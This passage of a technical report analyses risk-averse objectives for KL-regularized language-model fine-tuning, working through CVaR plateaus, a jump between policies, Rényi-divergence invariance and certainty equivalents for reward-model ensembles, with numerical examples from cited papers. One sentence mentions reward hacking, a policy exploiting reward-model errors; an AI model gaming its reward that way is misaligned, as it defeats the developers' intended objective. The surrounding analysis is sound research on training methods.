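If the objective averages the best $\alpha$ fraction of outcomes instead of the worst, the implied reward has a floor instead of a cap. Responses below $\eta^*$ keep their reference proportions, and reward differences above it count $1/\alpha$ times as much. In the three-response example with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\eta^*$ is 1 and the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.414, 0.502 and 0.084. The implied gap is 2 between A and B and zero between B and C, and the policy gives the harmful answer C more than twice as often as the risk-neutral optimum does. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the best twentieth of the reference policy's answers consists entirely of A, so the optimal policy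 is the reference policy.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned FlowMol, a generator of three-dimensional molecular structures, to produce stable molecules, with the best 10 percent as the tail. Their two-stage method raised the average reward in that tail from 161.5 to 183.4, compared with 167.1 for fine-tuning on the mean and 172.5 for three runs of Flow Density Control. The margins of error are wide, at 15.8 for the two-stage method and 11.8 for Flow Density Control, so this ranking is less certain than the one for images.

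Their method also kept 85.7 percent of molecules chemically valid, compared with 78.3 percent for fine-tuning on the mean. At first, too few samples exceeded the threshold to guide training, so they started with the whole distribution and gradually narrowed the tail. In a separate comparison with five training runs per setting, validity fell to 61.5 ± 27.6 percent for the best 1 percent.

De Santi and colleagues found the same trade-off between average quality and exceptional samples with an older version of FlowMol. The best 0.2 percent of samples had an average reward of 41.8 with Flow Density Control and 39.7 with fine-tuning on the mean, but the overall averages were 27.5 and 29.1. Flow Density Control used ten runs of two gradient steps each, while fine-tuning on the mean used 240 steps.

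### Is the threshold objective concave?

The lower-tail objective $G$ is not strictly concave in general, although Wang and colleagues claim it is in their Theorem 5.1. If it were, it would have at most one peak, so gradient ascent on $\eta$ would always find the best level. Their proof that this search converges also relies on concavity.

To see why, suppose that rewards under the reference policy have a density $f$. Raising $\eta$ changes $P_\eta$, the probability of a reward below $\eta$, in two ways. Responses at the threshold move into the region below it, which raises $P_\eta$ at the rate $f(\eta)/Z_\eta$. The penalty on every response already in that region also grows, which lowers $P_\eta$ at the rate $P_\eta(1-P_\eta)/(\alpha\beta)$. Since $G' = 1 - P_\eta/\alpha$,

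$$G''(\eta) = \frac{P_\eta(1-P_\eta)}{\alpha^2\beta} - \frac{f(\eta)}{\alpha Z_\eta}.$$

The appendix proof by Wang and colleagues has only the first term, with a minus sign. They omit the responses that cross the threshold and make a sign error when carrying over the calculation from the upper tail. For the upper tail, both corresponding terms are positive, so that objective is convex, as they claim, and its minimum is easy to find.

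At a stationary point of the lower-tail objective $P_\eta = \alpha$, and the point is a peak only if

$$\frac{f(\eta)}{Z_\eta} > \frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The left side is the density of the tilted policy's rewards at the threshold. When few responses have rewards near the threshold, a stationary point is a local minimum between two local maxima.

The conclusion of Theorem 5.1 does hold, apart from strictness, for the large class of reward distributions whose density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave, as it is for a normal distribution. $Z_\eta$ is the convolution of the reward density with $e^{-\max(z,0)/(\alpha\beta)}$, which is also log-concave. By a theorem of Prékopa, the convolution of two log-concave functions is log-concave, so $\log Z_\eta$ and therefore $G$ are concave. The two-dimensional normal test is in this class, but a distribution in which rewards are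 either clearly good or clearly bad is not.

### A jump between two policies

Let a bad response have reward 0 and a good one reward 1. Suppose that the reference policy gives the bad response 20 percent of the time, and let $\alpha = 0.1$. If $q$ is the probability of the bad response, then CVaR is 0 as long as $q \geq 0.1$, because the worst tenth of answers are then all bad, and $1 - 10q$ below that. The objective is

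$$J(q) = \max(0,\,1 - 10q) - \beta\Big[q\log\frac{q}{0.2} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.8}\Big].$$

The following values are for $\beta = 5.4$.

| Probability of the bad response | CVaR | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.045 | −0.045 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.198 | −0.198 |
| 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.429 | −0.029 |
| 0.038 | 0.62 | 0.617 | 0.003 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.825 | −0.025 |

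Reducing the share of bad responses from 20 to 10 percent doesn't improve CVaR, but it steadily increases the KL penalty. CVaR improves only when the share falls below 10 percent. The objective therefore has two local maxima, one at the reference policy and one where about 4 percent of responses are bad. As a function of the threshold $\eta$, $G$ peaks at $\eta = 0$ and $\eta = 1$ and is convex between them.

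The peak at $\eta = 0$ has value 0 for every $\beta$. The other peak exists for $\beta$ below 12.3, and its value is positive only for $\beta$ below 5.42. As $\beta$ rises past 5.42, the best policy therefore switches from 3.8 percent bad responses to 20 percent, the reference rate. At $\beta = 5.42$ the risk-neutral optimum gives 17.2 percent bad responses, so risk aversion can again make bad responses more frequent.

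The jump can also occur when rewards are continuous, as Wang and colleagues assume. Suppose we replace the rewards 0 and 1 with normal distributions centered there, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, and keep the proportions of 20 and 80 percent. The density is now smooth and positive everywhere. With $\beta = 5.35$, $G$ has peaks near $\eta = 0.001$ and $\eta = 0.97$, with values of −0.0156 and −0.0153, and a trough of −0.196 near $\eta = 0.43$. Its second derivative at $\eta = 0.5$ is 1.5, so $G$ is not concave.

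After smoothing, the best policy still switches between 3.9 and 19.8 percent bad responses, now at $\beta \approx 5.35$. Almost no responses have rewards near the trough, and the density there would have to exceed about 0.17 to rule out the switch.

The three-response example has the same problem at $\alpha = 0.05$. The reference policy gives the harmful response C 10 percent of the time, more than the tail level, so its CVaR is −3 and slightly reducing the probability of C does not raise it. The reference policy is therefore a local maximum with a value of −3, compared with 0.579 at the optimum. A third local maximum, with a value of −2.76, gives A 98.7 percent of the time.

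If Flow Density Control starts from the reference policy here, the quantile is $\eta_0 = -3$ and $\max(\eta_0 - r, 0)$ is zero for every response. The first run then trains on a constant reward and returns the reference policy, as does every later run. The two-stage method can also get stuck at the wrong peak if gradient ascent on $\eta$ starts near −3, and the bound for small errors in $\eta^*$ does not cover this case.

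As with entropic risk, scanning all levels avoids stopping at a lower peak. For a finite set of scored samples, the estimate of $G$ is convex between neighboring rewards, so its maximum is always at one of the sample rewards. A program can evaluate the estimate at each of these rewards and keep the one with the highest value.

### Blindness to success

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found the same plateau in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and called the result "blindness to success". Their policy-gradient method runs a batch of episodes and learns from the worst fraction $\alpha$, weighting each by its return minus the $\alpha$-quantile. If more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes end equally badly, all the selected episodes have a return equal to the quantile, so every weight is zero. The method also leaves out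 the better episodes, from which the policy could learn what to do instead.

In one test, an agent must reach a target in a maze. The short route crosses a zone where a guard appears in 20 percent of episodes and demands a payment averaging 32 points, while reaching the target earns 16 points. Early in training, as many as 90 percent of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard, and these all had the same low return. The standard CVaR method did not learn the longer, safe route.

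Greenberg and colleagues also prove that a lucky batch is unlikely to end the plateau. If the worst fraction $b > \alpha$ of episodes all have the same return and each batch has $N$ episodes, the probability of escaping the plateau within $n$ training steps is at most $n\,e^{-2N(b-\alpha)^2}$. For $\alpha = 0.05$, $b = 0.25$, batches of 400 and a million steps, the bound is below one in ten million. In the two-response example, $b$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, so with batches of 1,000 the bound is about two in a billion per step.

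To fix this, they start with $\alpha = 1$, which gives the mean, and gradually lower it to the target. They also deliberately sample difficult conditions. The policy trained with both methods learned the safe route.

In the two-response example, lowering $\alpha$ gradually also avoids the plateau under a KL penalty, but it does not always find the maximum of the objective. At $\beta = 5$, following the peak at $\eta = 1$ while $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.1 reduces the rate of bad responses from 17.0 to 3.3 percent, which is the global optimum. At $\beta = 8$, the same path ends at 6.7 percent, where the objective is −0.23, below the reference policy's 0. A developer who mainly wants fewer bad answers might still prefer the resulting policy.

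*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addresses the plateau by mixing a risk-neutral policy, which learns from all episodes, with an adjustable one, which learns from the tail. The mixing weights depend on the state. The risk-neutral part produces some better outcomes early, so the worst outcomes are no longer all the same. In the paper's maze, the trained policy relied on the adjustable part mainly near the start, where the safe and risky routes divide.

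A third remedy is to make the reward less coarse. In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train language models on questions with checkable answers, where a response earns 1 if correct and 0 if not. They derive the gradient of lower-tail CVaR, which weights each response by $-\max(\eta - r, 0)/\alpha$, where $\eta$ is the current policy's $\alpha$-quantile. This is the capped reward from Wang and colleagues' second stage, except that the cap moves during training.

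A single question gives only two possible rewards, so Ren and colleagues bundle several questions and use the total score. A bundle of five questions, for example, has six possible scores, so the lowest scores are less likely to be all the same. Ren and colleagues report better results in mathematical reasoning and code generation than GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes the mean reward. Their full objective combines several parts of the reward distribution and has no KL penalty toward a reference policy, so these results do not test the closed-form solution. Bundling also changes what counts as risk, because a low total can come from a hard set of questions as well as from an unlucky draw of answers.

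## Why risk aversion changes nothing when the KL penalty is counted inside the risk

In the last two sections, the developer computed the risk of the reward and then subtracted the KL penalty, and risk aversion changed the optimal policy. If the developer instead subtracts each response's share of the penalty from its reward before applying the risk functional, the optimum is the ordinary Gibbs policy, whatever the degree of risk aversion.

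### The proof

With the prompt left out of the notation, the objective is the risk functional of the net reward:

$$\rho_{y\sim\pi}\big[G_\pi(y)\big], \qquad G_\pi(y) = r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Assume that $\rho$ values a sure amount at itself and never values a random amount above its mean. Every optimized certainty equivalent has both properties, including entropic risk and lower-tail CVaR. So does mean-variance, because the argument does not need monotonicity. Then, for every policy,

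$$\rho[G_\pi] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_\pi] \;=\; \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) \;\leq\; \beta\log Z.$$

A risk-averse objective values the net reward, which is the reward minus the per-response KL penalty, at no more than its mean. By the identity behind DPO's closed form, that mean equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the Gibbs policy, so no policy can exceed $\beta\log Z$. Korbak and colleagues obtain the same upper bound from Jensen's inequality. The Gibbs policy gives every response the same net reward, $\beta\log Z$, a property that Brekelmans and colleagues call indifference. A constant carries no risk, so the Gibbs policy attains the bound. Any other policy has a positive KL divergence from $\pi^*$ and falls short, so the optimum is unique.

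The implied reward therefore equals the true reward up to a constant, and the DPO loss needs no change. The general statement and numerical examples in this section are this report's own.

The next table compares four policies from the three-response example, with $\beta = 4$. The second row is the optimal policy for entropic risk with $\lambda = 0.5$ when the KL penalty is outside the risk.

| Policy | Probability of C | Net reward of C | Mean of $G_\pi$ | Entropic risk of $G_\pi$, $\lambda = 0.5$ | CVaR of $G_\pi$, $\alpha = 0.05$ |
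|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | −3.00 | 0.900 | 0.161 | −3.000 |
| Optimum with the penalty outside | 0.0025 | 11.7 | 0.978 | 0.955 | 0.916 |
| Gibbs | 0.036 | 1.087 | 1.087 | 1.087 | 1.087 |
| Always A | 0 | – | −2.816 | −2.816 | −2.816 |

The column for C explains the result. As a harmful response becomes rarer, its log-ratio falls and its net reward rises. Under the Gibbs policy this increase exactly offsets C's low reward, and under the second policy C is the best outcome. A tail average of net rewards then leaves out the harmful answers. Such an average is hard to defend as a measure of harm, since a user who receives answer C is no better off because it was unlikely.

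### Entropic risk and the Rényi divergence

For entropic risk, the whole objective reduces to a single divergence. The Rényi divergence of order $a$, for positive $a \neq 1$, is

$$D_a(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log\sum_y p(y)^a\,q(y)^{1-a}.$$

It tends to the KL divergence as $a$ approaches 1 and never decreases as $a$ grows. Inserting the net reward into the entropic risk gives

$$-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{-\lambda G_\pi}\big] = -\frac1\lambda\log\sum_y \pi(y)^{1+\lambda\beta}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)^{-\lambda\beta} = -\beta\,D_{1+\lambda\beta}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

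The second argument of the divergence is the Gibbs policy before normalization. Dividing it by $Z$ turns the objective into $\beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{1+\lambda\beta}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, whose first term does not depend on $\pi$. A Rényi divergence of positive order is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is again $\pi^*$.

Risk aversion changes only how much the objective falls for policies other than the Gibbs policy. In the example, the divergence of the reference policy from the Gibbs policy is 0.047 at order 1, the risk-neutral case, and 0.231 at order 3, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$. Multiplying these divergences by 4 and subtracting the results from 1.087 gives the reference policy's values in the table, 0.900 and 0.161.

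The objective also has no local maximum other than the Gibbs policy. For $\lambda > 0$ the sum inside the logarithm is convex in the policy, so moving in a straight line toward the Gibbs policy always improves the objective. This did not hold when the penalty was outside the risk, where a small change in $\beta$ could switch the optimum between two very different policies.

### Risk-seeking functionals

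The proof fails for a risk-seeking functional because its first inequality reverses. In the entropic case, the Rényi form shows that the Gibbs policy remains the unique optimum as long as the order $1 + \lambda\beta$ is positive, which means $\lambda > -1/\beta$. At $\lambda = -1/\beta$, every policy that gives all responses some probability scores exactly $\beta\log Z$. For smaller $\lambda$, the Gibbs policy is the worst policy, and the objective is unbounded above. With $\beta = 4$, the boundary is $\lambda = -0.25$. At $\lambda = -0.5$, a policy that gives C one time in a million and otherwise keeps the Gibbs proportions scores 15.4, and making C rarer raises the score.

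Upper-tail CVaR has no such safe range. Near the Gibbs policy, a small change of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the mean by order $\varepsilon^2$ but spreads the net rewards by order $\varepsilon$, which raises the average of the best outcomes. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the optimal policy in the example gives the harmful response half the time and splits the other half between A and B in their Gibbs proportions. Because A and B then have low probabilities, each has a net reward of 3.71, well above 1.087.

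Value-at-risk, a common risk measure that scores a policy by a quantile of its outcomes, fails in a similar way. In the example, the best score for the 0.2-quantile of the net reward is 1.83, which a policy approaches by giving C just under 20 percent of the time. The first inequality does not apply because a quantile can exceed the mean.

### When the environment is random

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, prove the entropic result for sequences of decisions. They start from control as inference, which treats a control problem as matching a target distribution over whole trajectories. They show that replacing the usual KL divergence with a Rényi divergence gives a risk-sensitive control problem with the log-probability of each action inside the exponential. If each action has only one possible result, the risk-neutral optimal policy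 solves this problem for every positive order. Bhole and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the worst-case form of the risk, because an adversary who may only reweight possible events then has nothing to reweight.

Generating text is such a case. The next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, and the log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the response. The result is therefore the same whether a response is treated as one action or as one action per token.

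Risk aversion does change the optimal policy when the environment is random, for example when a model calls an unreliable tool or waits for a user's reply. Ito and Kashima's optimum is then the Gibbs policy for risk-adjusted action values, as in the control problems of Bhole and colleagues. Risk aversion applies to the randomness that the policy cannot control, but not to the randomness that the policy adds. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki, 2026) extends the identity to systems continuously disturbed by noise. There, the two problems match only if the penalty on control effort is divided by the Rényi order.

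Ito and Kashima also used a simulated pendulum to test a learning algorithm based on the risk-sensitive objective. They trained policies on a pendulum of length 1 and tested them at lengths 1.25 and 1.5, where the more risk-averse settings lost less performance. The pendulum's motion is deterministic, so their theorem implies that all these settings have the same exact optimum, and performance during training did not differ significantly. The difference in robustness probably came from approximation in the neural networks or from chance, since they tested one selected policy per setting.

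A penalty outside the risk can also leave the policy unchanged if it has the right form. In a second version, Ito and Kashima replace the log-probability with a Rényi entropy whose order depends on the risk parameter, and for a single decision the optimum is again the ordinary Gibbs policy.

### Risk over prompts

So far the prompt has been fixed. Developers may also worry about prompts on which the model does badly, and apply the risk functional across prompts to the policy's value $J_x(\pi)$ on each one. If the policy can take any distribution for each prompt, using the Gibbs policy for each prompt maximizes every $J_x$ at once. It is therefore still optimal, since no other policy gets a higher value under a monotone functional.

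The same holds if one pools prompts and responses and takes the risk of all net rewards together. For an optimized certainty equivalent with utility $u$ and any level $\eta$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[u(G_\pi - \eta)\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[u\big(\mathbb{E}_y[G_\pi\,|\,x] - \eta\big)\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[u\big(\beta\log Z(x) - \eta\big)\big],$$

and the Gibbs policy turns both inequalities into equalities. Some risk remains, because $\beta\log Z(x)$ differs between prompts, but no policy can remove it.

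Suppose 80 percent of prompts are harmless and 20 percent are dangerous. Answering has a reward of 1 on a harmless prompt and −2 on a dangerous one, and declining always has a reward of 0. The reference policy answers half the time, and $\beta = 1$. A model that can tell the prompts apart should answer 73 percent of the harmless ones and 12 percent of the dangerous ones. This policy is still optimal under CVaR over the worst 20 percent of prompts, but other policies are too. Any policy that answers 12 percent of the dangerous prompts and more than about 2 percent of the harmless ones scores the same.

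Suppose the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt, so it must answer both at the same rate. Maximizing the mean gives an answer rate of 60 percent. Maximizing the CVaR over prompts gives 12 percent, which is right for dangerous prompts but far too low for the rest. Risk aversion over prompts therefore determines which prompts a limited model serves badly.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for training on pairwise preferences. In its method, risk over prompts or sampled responses affects the course of training but not the solution for each prompt, while risk over annotators or the responses used for comparison does change the solution.

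### Training code that subtracts the KL term first

A developer who follows the standard RLHF recipe of training on net rewards, but averages only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them for each prompt, is optimizing the objective in the proof above. If the model is flexible enough and training is complete, changing $\alpha$ has no effect, and the only way to make harmful answers rarer for a given reward is to reduce $\beta$. The risk level does have an effect if the developer instead averages the worst fraction of the raw rewards and then subtracts the mean KL penalty.

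Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use the net-reward form explicitly. They train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so that users can choose a level of caution, and they maximize the average over prompts of the CVaR of $G_\pi$. If policies are unrestricted, the same policy maximizes this objective at every $\alpha$, and the maximum is always the average of $\beta\log Z(x)$.

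Nevertheless, with the evaluation held fixed, changing $\alpha$ changed their trained model's worst outputs smoothly and mostly in the expected direction. The exact optimum cannot explain this, but limited model capacity can. Most of the experiments use a model with 70 million parameters, which is unlikely to reach the Gibbs policy on every prompt. The choice of $\alpha$ then affects which errors remain, just as a higher Rényi order more heavily penalizes responses that the model makes much more likely than the Gibbs policy does. Incomplete training could have a similar effect.

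The gradient needs care too, because the net reward depends on the policy's own probabilities. Ordinary policy-gradient code treats it as a fixed number, which is harmless for the mean because the omitted term averages to zero. For CVaR it does not. The formula of Liu and colleagues weights each sampled response by

$$\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(\eta - G_\pi,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}\{G_\pi \leq \eta\},$$

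where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Take the reference policy of the three-response example with $\alpha = 0.05$, where $\eta = -3$. The first two terms add up to −3 for every response, so code without the last term would leave the policy where it is. The last term subtracts another 80 for C alone and pushes its probability down. With the penalty inside the risk, the plateau of the previous section disappears, but only if the code includes this term.

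Liu and colleagues attribute the same objective to an earlier method, RA-RLHF, but the paper that introduced it, *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025), describes something different. In each training step, the algorithm samples a batch of responses to many prompts, scores them with the reward model and keeps those with the lowest scores. It subtracts the KL term only afterwards, in the update on the selected responses. Because the ranking uses raw rewards and the average uses net rewards, neither the invariance result nor the solutions with the penalty outside the risk apply directly.

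Taken literally for a single prompt, this hybrid objective applies no KL penalty to responses outside the tail. With $\alpha = 0.2$ in the three-response example, its maximum is 5.63, reached by a policy that gives A 80 percent of the time, B 18.8 percent and C 1.2 percent. Training may end at a different policy, because it also adjusts $\beta$ along the way and learns only from the selected responses.

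Chaudhary and colleagues had GPT-2, a small language model, continue film reviews in a positive tone, and tested it on the most negative openings. They report a higher average sentiment score with RA-RLHF (−0.44) than with ordinary RLHF (−1.16) or supervised fine-tuning alone (−2.47). The standard deviations over three training runs were 0.51 for RA-RLHF and 0.37 for RLHF.

Because its batches mix prompts, RA-RLHF spends more of its training on difficult prompts. This is risk aversion over prompts in a small model, where the example above predicts a real effect. The algorithm also sets $\beta$ from the KL divergence of the selected responses, so the final coefficient may differ from that of the RLHF baseline. Isolating the effect of aversion to bad responses would require comparing RA-RLHF with ordinary RLHF that uses the same $\beta$ and the same emphasis on difficult prompts.

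## Uncertain reward for a given response, and the certainty equivalent

When people or reward models disagree about a response, its reward $R(x,y)$ is uncertain. If the developer is averse to that uncertainty but still averages over the responses the policy samples, the optimal policy is the ordinary Gibbs policy with each reward replaced by its certainty equivalent.

### One number per response

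The objective, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\rho(R(x,y))] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, applies the risk functional to the reward of one fixed response at a time. The policy determines how often that response appears, but it has no influence on how people or reward models score it, so $c(x,y) = \rho(R(x,y))$ is a fixed number. The objective is therefore the risk-neutral one with $c$ in place of $r$, and

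$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{c(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_c(x)}, \qquad \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = c(x,y) - \beta\log Z_c(x).$$

The implied reward equals the certainty equivalent up to a constant for each prompt, which cancels when comparing two responses. The problems with risk aversion over the sampled response do not arise here. Apart from the KL penalty, the objective is linear in the policy, so it has one optimum. The argument works for any $\rho$, even a quantile. This derivation and the numerical examples that follow are this report's own calculations.

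In the three-response example, suppose that eight of ten reward models give A a score of 3 and the other two give it −2, while all ten agree on B and C. A's mean score is still 2, so the risk-neutral policy does not change. Under entropic risk with $\lambda = 1$, the certainty equivalent of A is

$$-\log\big(0.8\,e^{-3} + 0.2\,e^{2}\big) = -0.417,$$

which is below B's sure 1. With $\beta = 4$, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0.248, 0.708 and 0.043, compared with 0.377, 0.587 and 0.036 without risk aversion.

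The harmful response C gains probability because this kind of risk aversion penalizes disagreement between reward models, and the models all give C the same low score. Lowering A's score makes A less likely, and B and C gain the probability A loses in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

*DARC* (2026) applies the same certainty equivalent without retraining. It generates several candidate answers, estimates the entropic value of each from multiple ratings, and returns the one with the highest estimate. It can also cap or penalize the risk premium, which is the amount by which the mean exceeds the certainty equivalent. In the example, A's premium is 2.42, so a cap of 2 would exclude A.

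### Two derivations with opposite signs

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a certainty equivalent from each of two starting points. In the robust derivation, an adversary replaces the distribution $p$ of a response's reward with another distribution $Q$ and is penalized by $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The Bayesian derivation starts by treating the Gibbs policy as a posterior distribution. Fan describes this as a generalized Bayes update, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ in the role of the likelihood.

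Hahami and colleagues turn that likelihood into the probability of an event. They introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether a response is "optimal" and set the probability of yes to $e^{r/\beta}$, after shifting all rewards so that the largest possible one is zero. If the reward is uncertain, averaging over it gives $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, and Bayes' rule then gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. Matching this to the Gibbs form identifies the effective reward. The two results are

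$$c_{\text{robust}} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big], \qquad c_{\text{Bayes}} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

The robust value is entropic risk with $\lambda = 1/\beta$ and is never above the mean, while the Bayesian value is the risk-seeking version and is never below the mean. In the example with $\beta = 4$, the robust value of A is 1.38 and the Bayesian value is 2.38.

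Both values have the Donsker–Varadhan form, which shifts the belief $p$ about the reward to another distribution, with a KL penalty. The two derivations give different values because the Bayesian one shifts $p$ toward high rewards and the robust one shifts it toward low rewards.

A response being optimal is evidence that its reward is high, so conditioning on optimality raises the weight of the eight favorable reward models from 80 to 93 percent. The adversary instead raises the weight of the two unfavorable ones from 20 to 47 percent. A response with an uncertain reward gains from the first change and loses from the second.

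Bayesian reasoning alone does not require optimism, because the KL-regularized objective is linear in the reward. A developer who averages it over their beliefs about the reward gets the same objective with the mean reward. Optimism comes from assuming that the probability of being optimal is exponential in the reward. The exponential is convex, so spread in the reward raises the average probability. Hahami and colleagues therefore claim only that the optimistic value is optimal under that likelihood and when robustness is not a concern. Someone worried about reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model, has a reason to prefer the robust value.

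### Ensemble rules as special cases

Before this work, developers had combined the scores of several reward models by simple rules. Coste and colleagues compared three of them in 2024: the mean, the minimum (worst-case optimization), and the mean minus a tunable multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization). Hahami and colleagues show how all three relate to the robust value by expanding it in powers of $1/\beta$. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, the expansion is

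$$c_{\text{robust}} = \mu - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{\lambda^2}{6}\,\kappa_3 - \frac{\lambda^3}{24}\,\kappa_4 + \cdots$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the reward, $\kappa_3$ is its third central moment, which measures skewness, and $\kappa_4$ measures how heavy its tails are. In the Bayesian value, the $\sigma^2$ and $\kappa_4$ terms change sign, but the $\kappa_3$ term does not.

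As $\beta$ grows, every term after the mean vanishes. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the adversary can move all the weight to the lowest score, so the value approaches the minimum. For a normal distribution, all terms after the variance are zero, so the value is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. This is uncertainty-weighted optimization with a variance coefficient of $1/(2\beta)$. The expansion also holds for entropic risk with any other $\lambda$, and its first two terms give the Gaussian rule, $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2/2$.

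The next table applies these rules to response A, whose scores have mean 2 and variance 4. In each case, $\beta = 4$, B's score is 1, and C's score is −3.

| Rule for A's score | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian value, $\lambda = -1/4$ | 2.38 | 0.400 | 0.566 | 0.035 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 0.377 | 0.587 | 0.036 |
| Gaussian rule, $\lambda = 1/4$ | 1.50 | 0.348 | 0.614 | 0.038 |
| Entropic risk, $\lambda = 1/4$ | 1.38 | 0.341 | 0.621 | 0.038 |
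| Gaussian rule, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.00 | 0.268 | 0.689 | 0.042 |
| Entropic risk, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.42 | 0.248 | 0.708 | 0.043 |
| Worst case | −2.00 | 0.182 | 0.771 | 0.047 |

The Gaussian rule gives A too high a value here, because the scores are skewed toward the low side ($\kappa_3 = -12$) and the rule ignores skewness. Above $\lambda \approx 1.44$ the value is too low. When $\lambda$ exceeds 2, it falls below −2, the lowest score any of the ten models gave A, so the rule would rank A below a response that all ten scored at −2. Hahami and colleagues point out the same failure for an ensemble split eight to two. Mean-variance violated monotonicity in the same way earlier, but here the violation affects the ranking of individual responses.

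They nevertheless recommend the Gaussian rule as the default for small ensembles, since skewness is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 percent with five reward models and normally distributed scores. The direct estimate of the exponential average also tends to give scores that are too high. If each newly trained reward model had a 20 percent chance of giving A a score of −2, an ensemble of five would contain no such model 33 percent of the time, and in those cases every rule in the table would give A a score of 3.

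Ensemble members can also make the same error, which no rule for combining their scores can detect. Hahami and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that reward models can share failure modes and that taking the minimum score can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are highly correlated. Hahami and colleagues report no training runs, so their framework explains the existing rules, but they have not yet shown that the exact formula trains better policies.

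The same calculation applies when the scores measure different things. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) uses a soft minimum, approximated by the mean minus a variance penalty, to combine up to 17 reward signals for one response, such as correctness, safety and formatting. This is meant to stop a high score on one criterion from hiding a failure on another. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, its largest model scored 0.254, compared with 0.207 for a method that does not penalize the variance.

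### Tying risk aversion to the KL coefficient

Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the penalties on the policy and the adversary. They say they do this for simplicity. They also say that the two coefficients have different roles and that the adversary's could be a multiple of $\beta$. Still, they present $1/(2\beta)$ as a principled default that removes a free parameter.

The tie has a simple meaning in terms of the policy. Reward model $i$ alone would multiply the reference probability of a response by $w_i = e^{r_i/\beta}$, before normalization. For each way of combining the reward models, the combined factor is an average of the $w_i$:

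- the Bayesian value gives their arithmetic mean;
- the mean reward gives their geometric mean;
- the robust value with $\lambda = 1/\beta$ gives their harmonic mean;
- the worst case gives their minimum.

For A these factors are 1.81, 1.65, 1.41 and 0.61, compared with 1.28 for B. For a general $\lambda$ the combined factor is the power mean of order $-\lambda\beta$, so it depends on risk aversion and the KL coefficient only through their product.

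One good reason to link $\lambda$ and $\beta$ is that both depend on the unit of reward, but their product does not. Doubling all rewards and $\beta$ while keeping $\lambda\beta$ fixed leaves the policy unchanged. But this argument supports any fixed product, not 1 in particular. In the running example, $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, so the product is 4.

Another argument for linking caution to $\beta$ is that a weak KL penalty lets the policy move to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's errors are likely to be larger. Caution should then rise as $\beta$ falls. This argument makes sense for errors in a reward model but much less for disagreement among people, which does not depend on how far the policy moves.

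Tying $\lambda$ to $\beta$ has a side effect in either case. A's probability is 0.332 at $\beta = 8$, 0.341 at $\beta = 4$, 0.291 at $\beta = 2$ and 0.108 at $\beta = 1$. With mean scores, it would be 0.575 at $\beta = 1$. A developer who reduces $\beta$ to get more high-reward responses can therefore get less of the one with the highest mean reward. Tuning $\beta$ and $\lambda$ separately would avoid this but would add a parameter to choose.

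### What DPO learns from pooled labels

DPO would learn the certainty equivalent if people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model with $c(x,y)$ as the reward. Labels pooled from people who disagree do not follow this model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the training data, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed.

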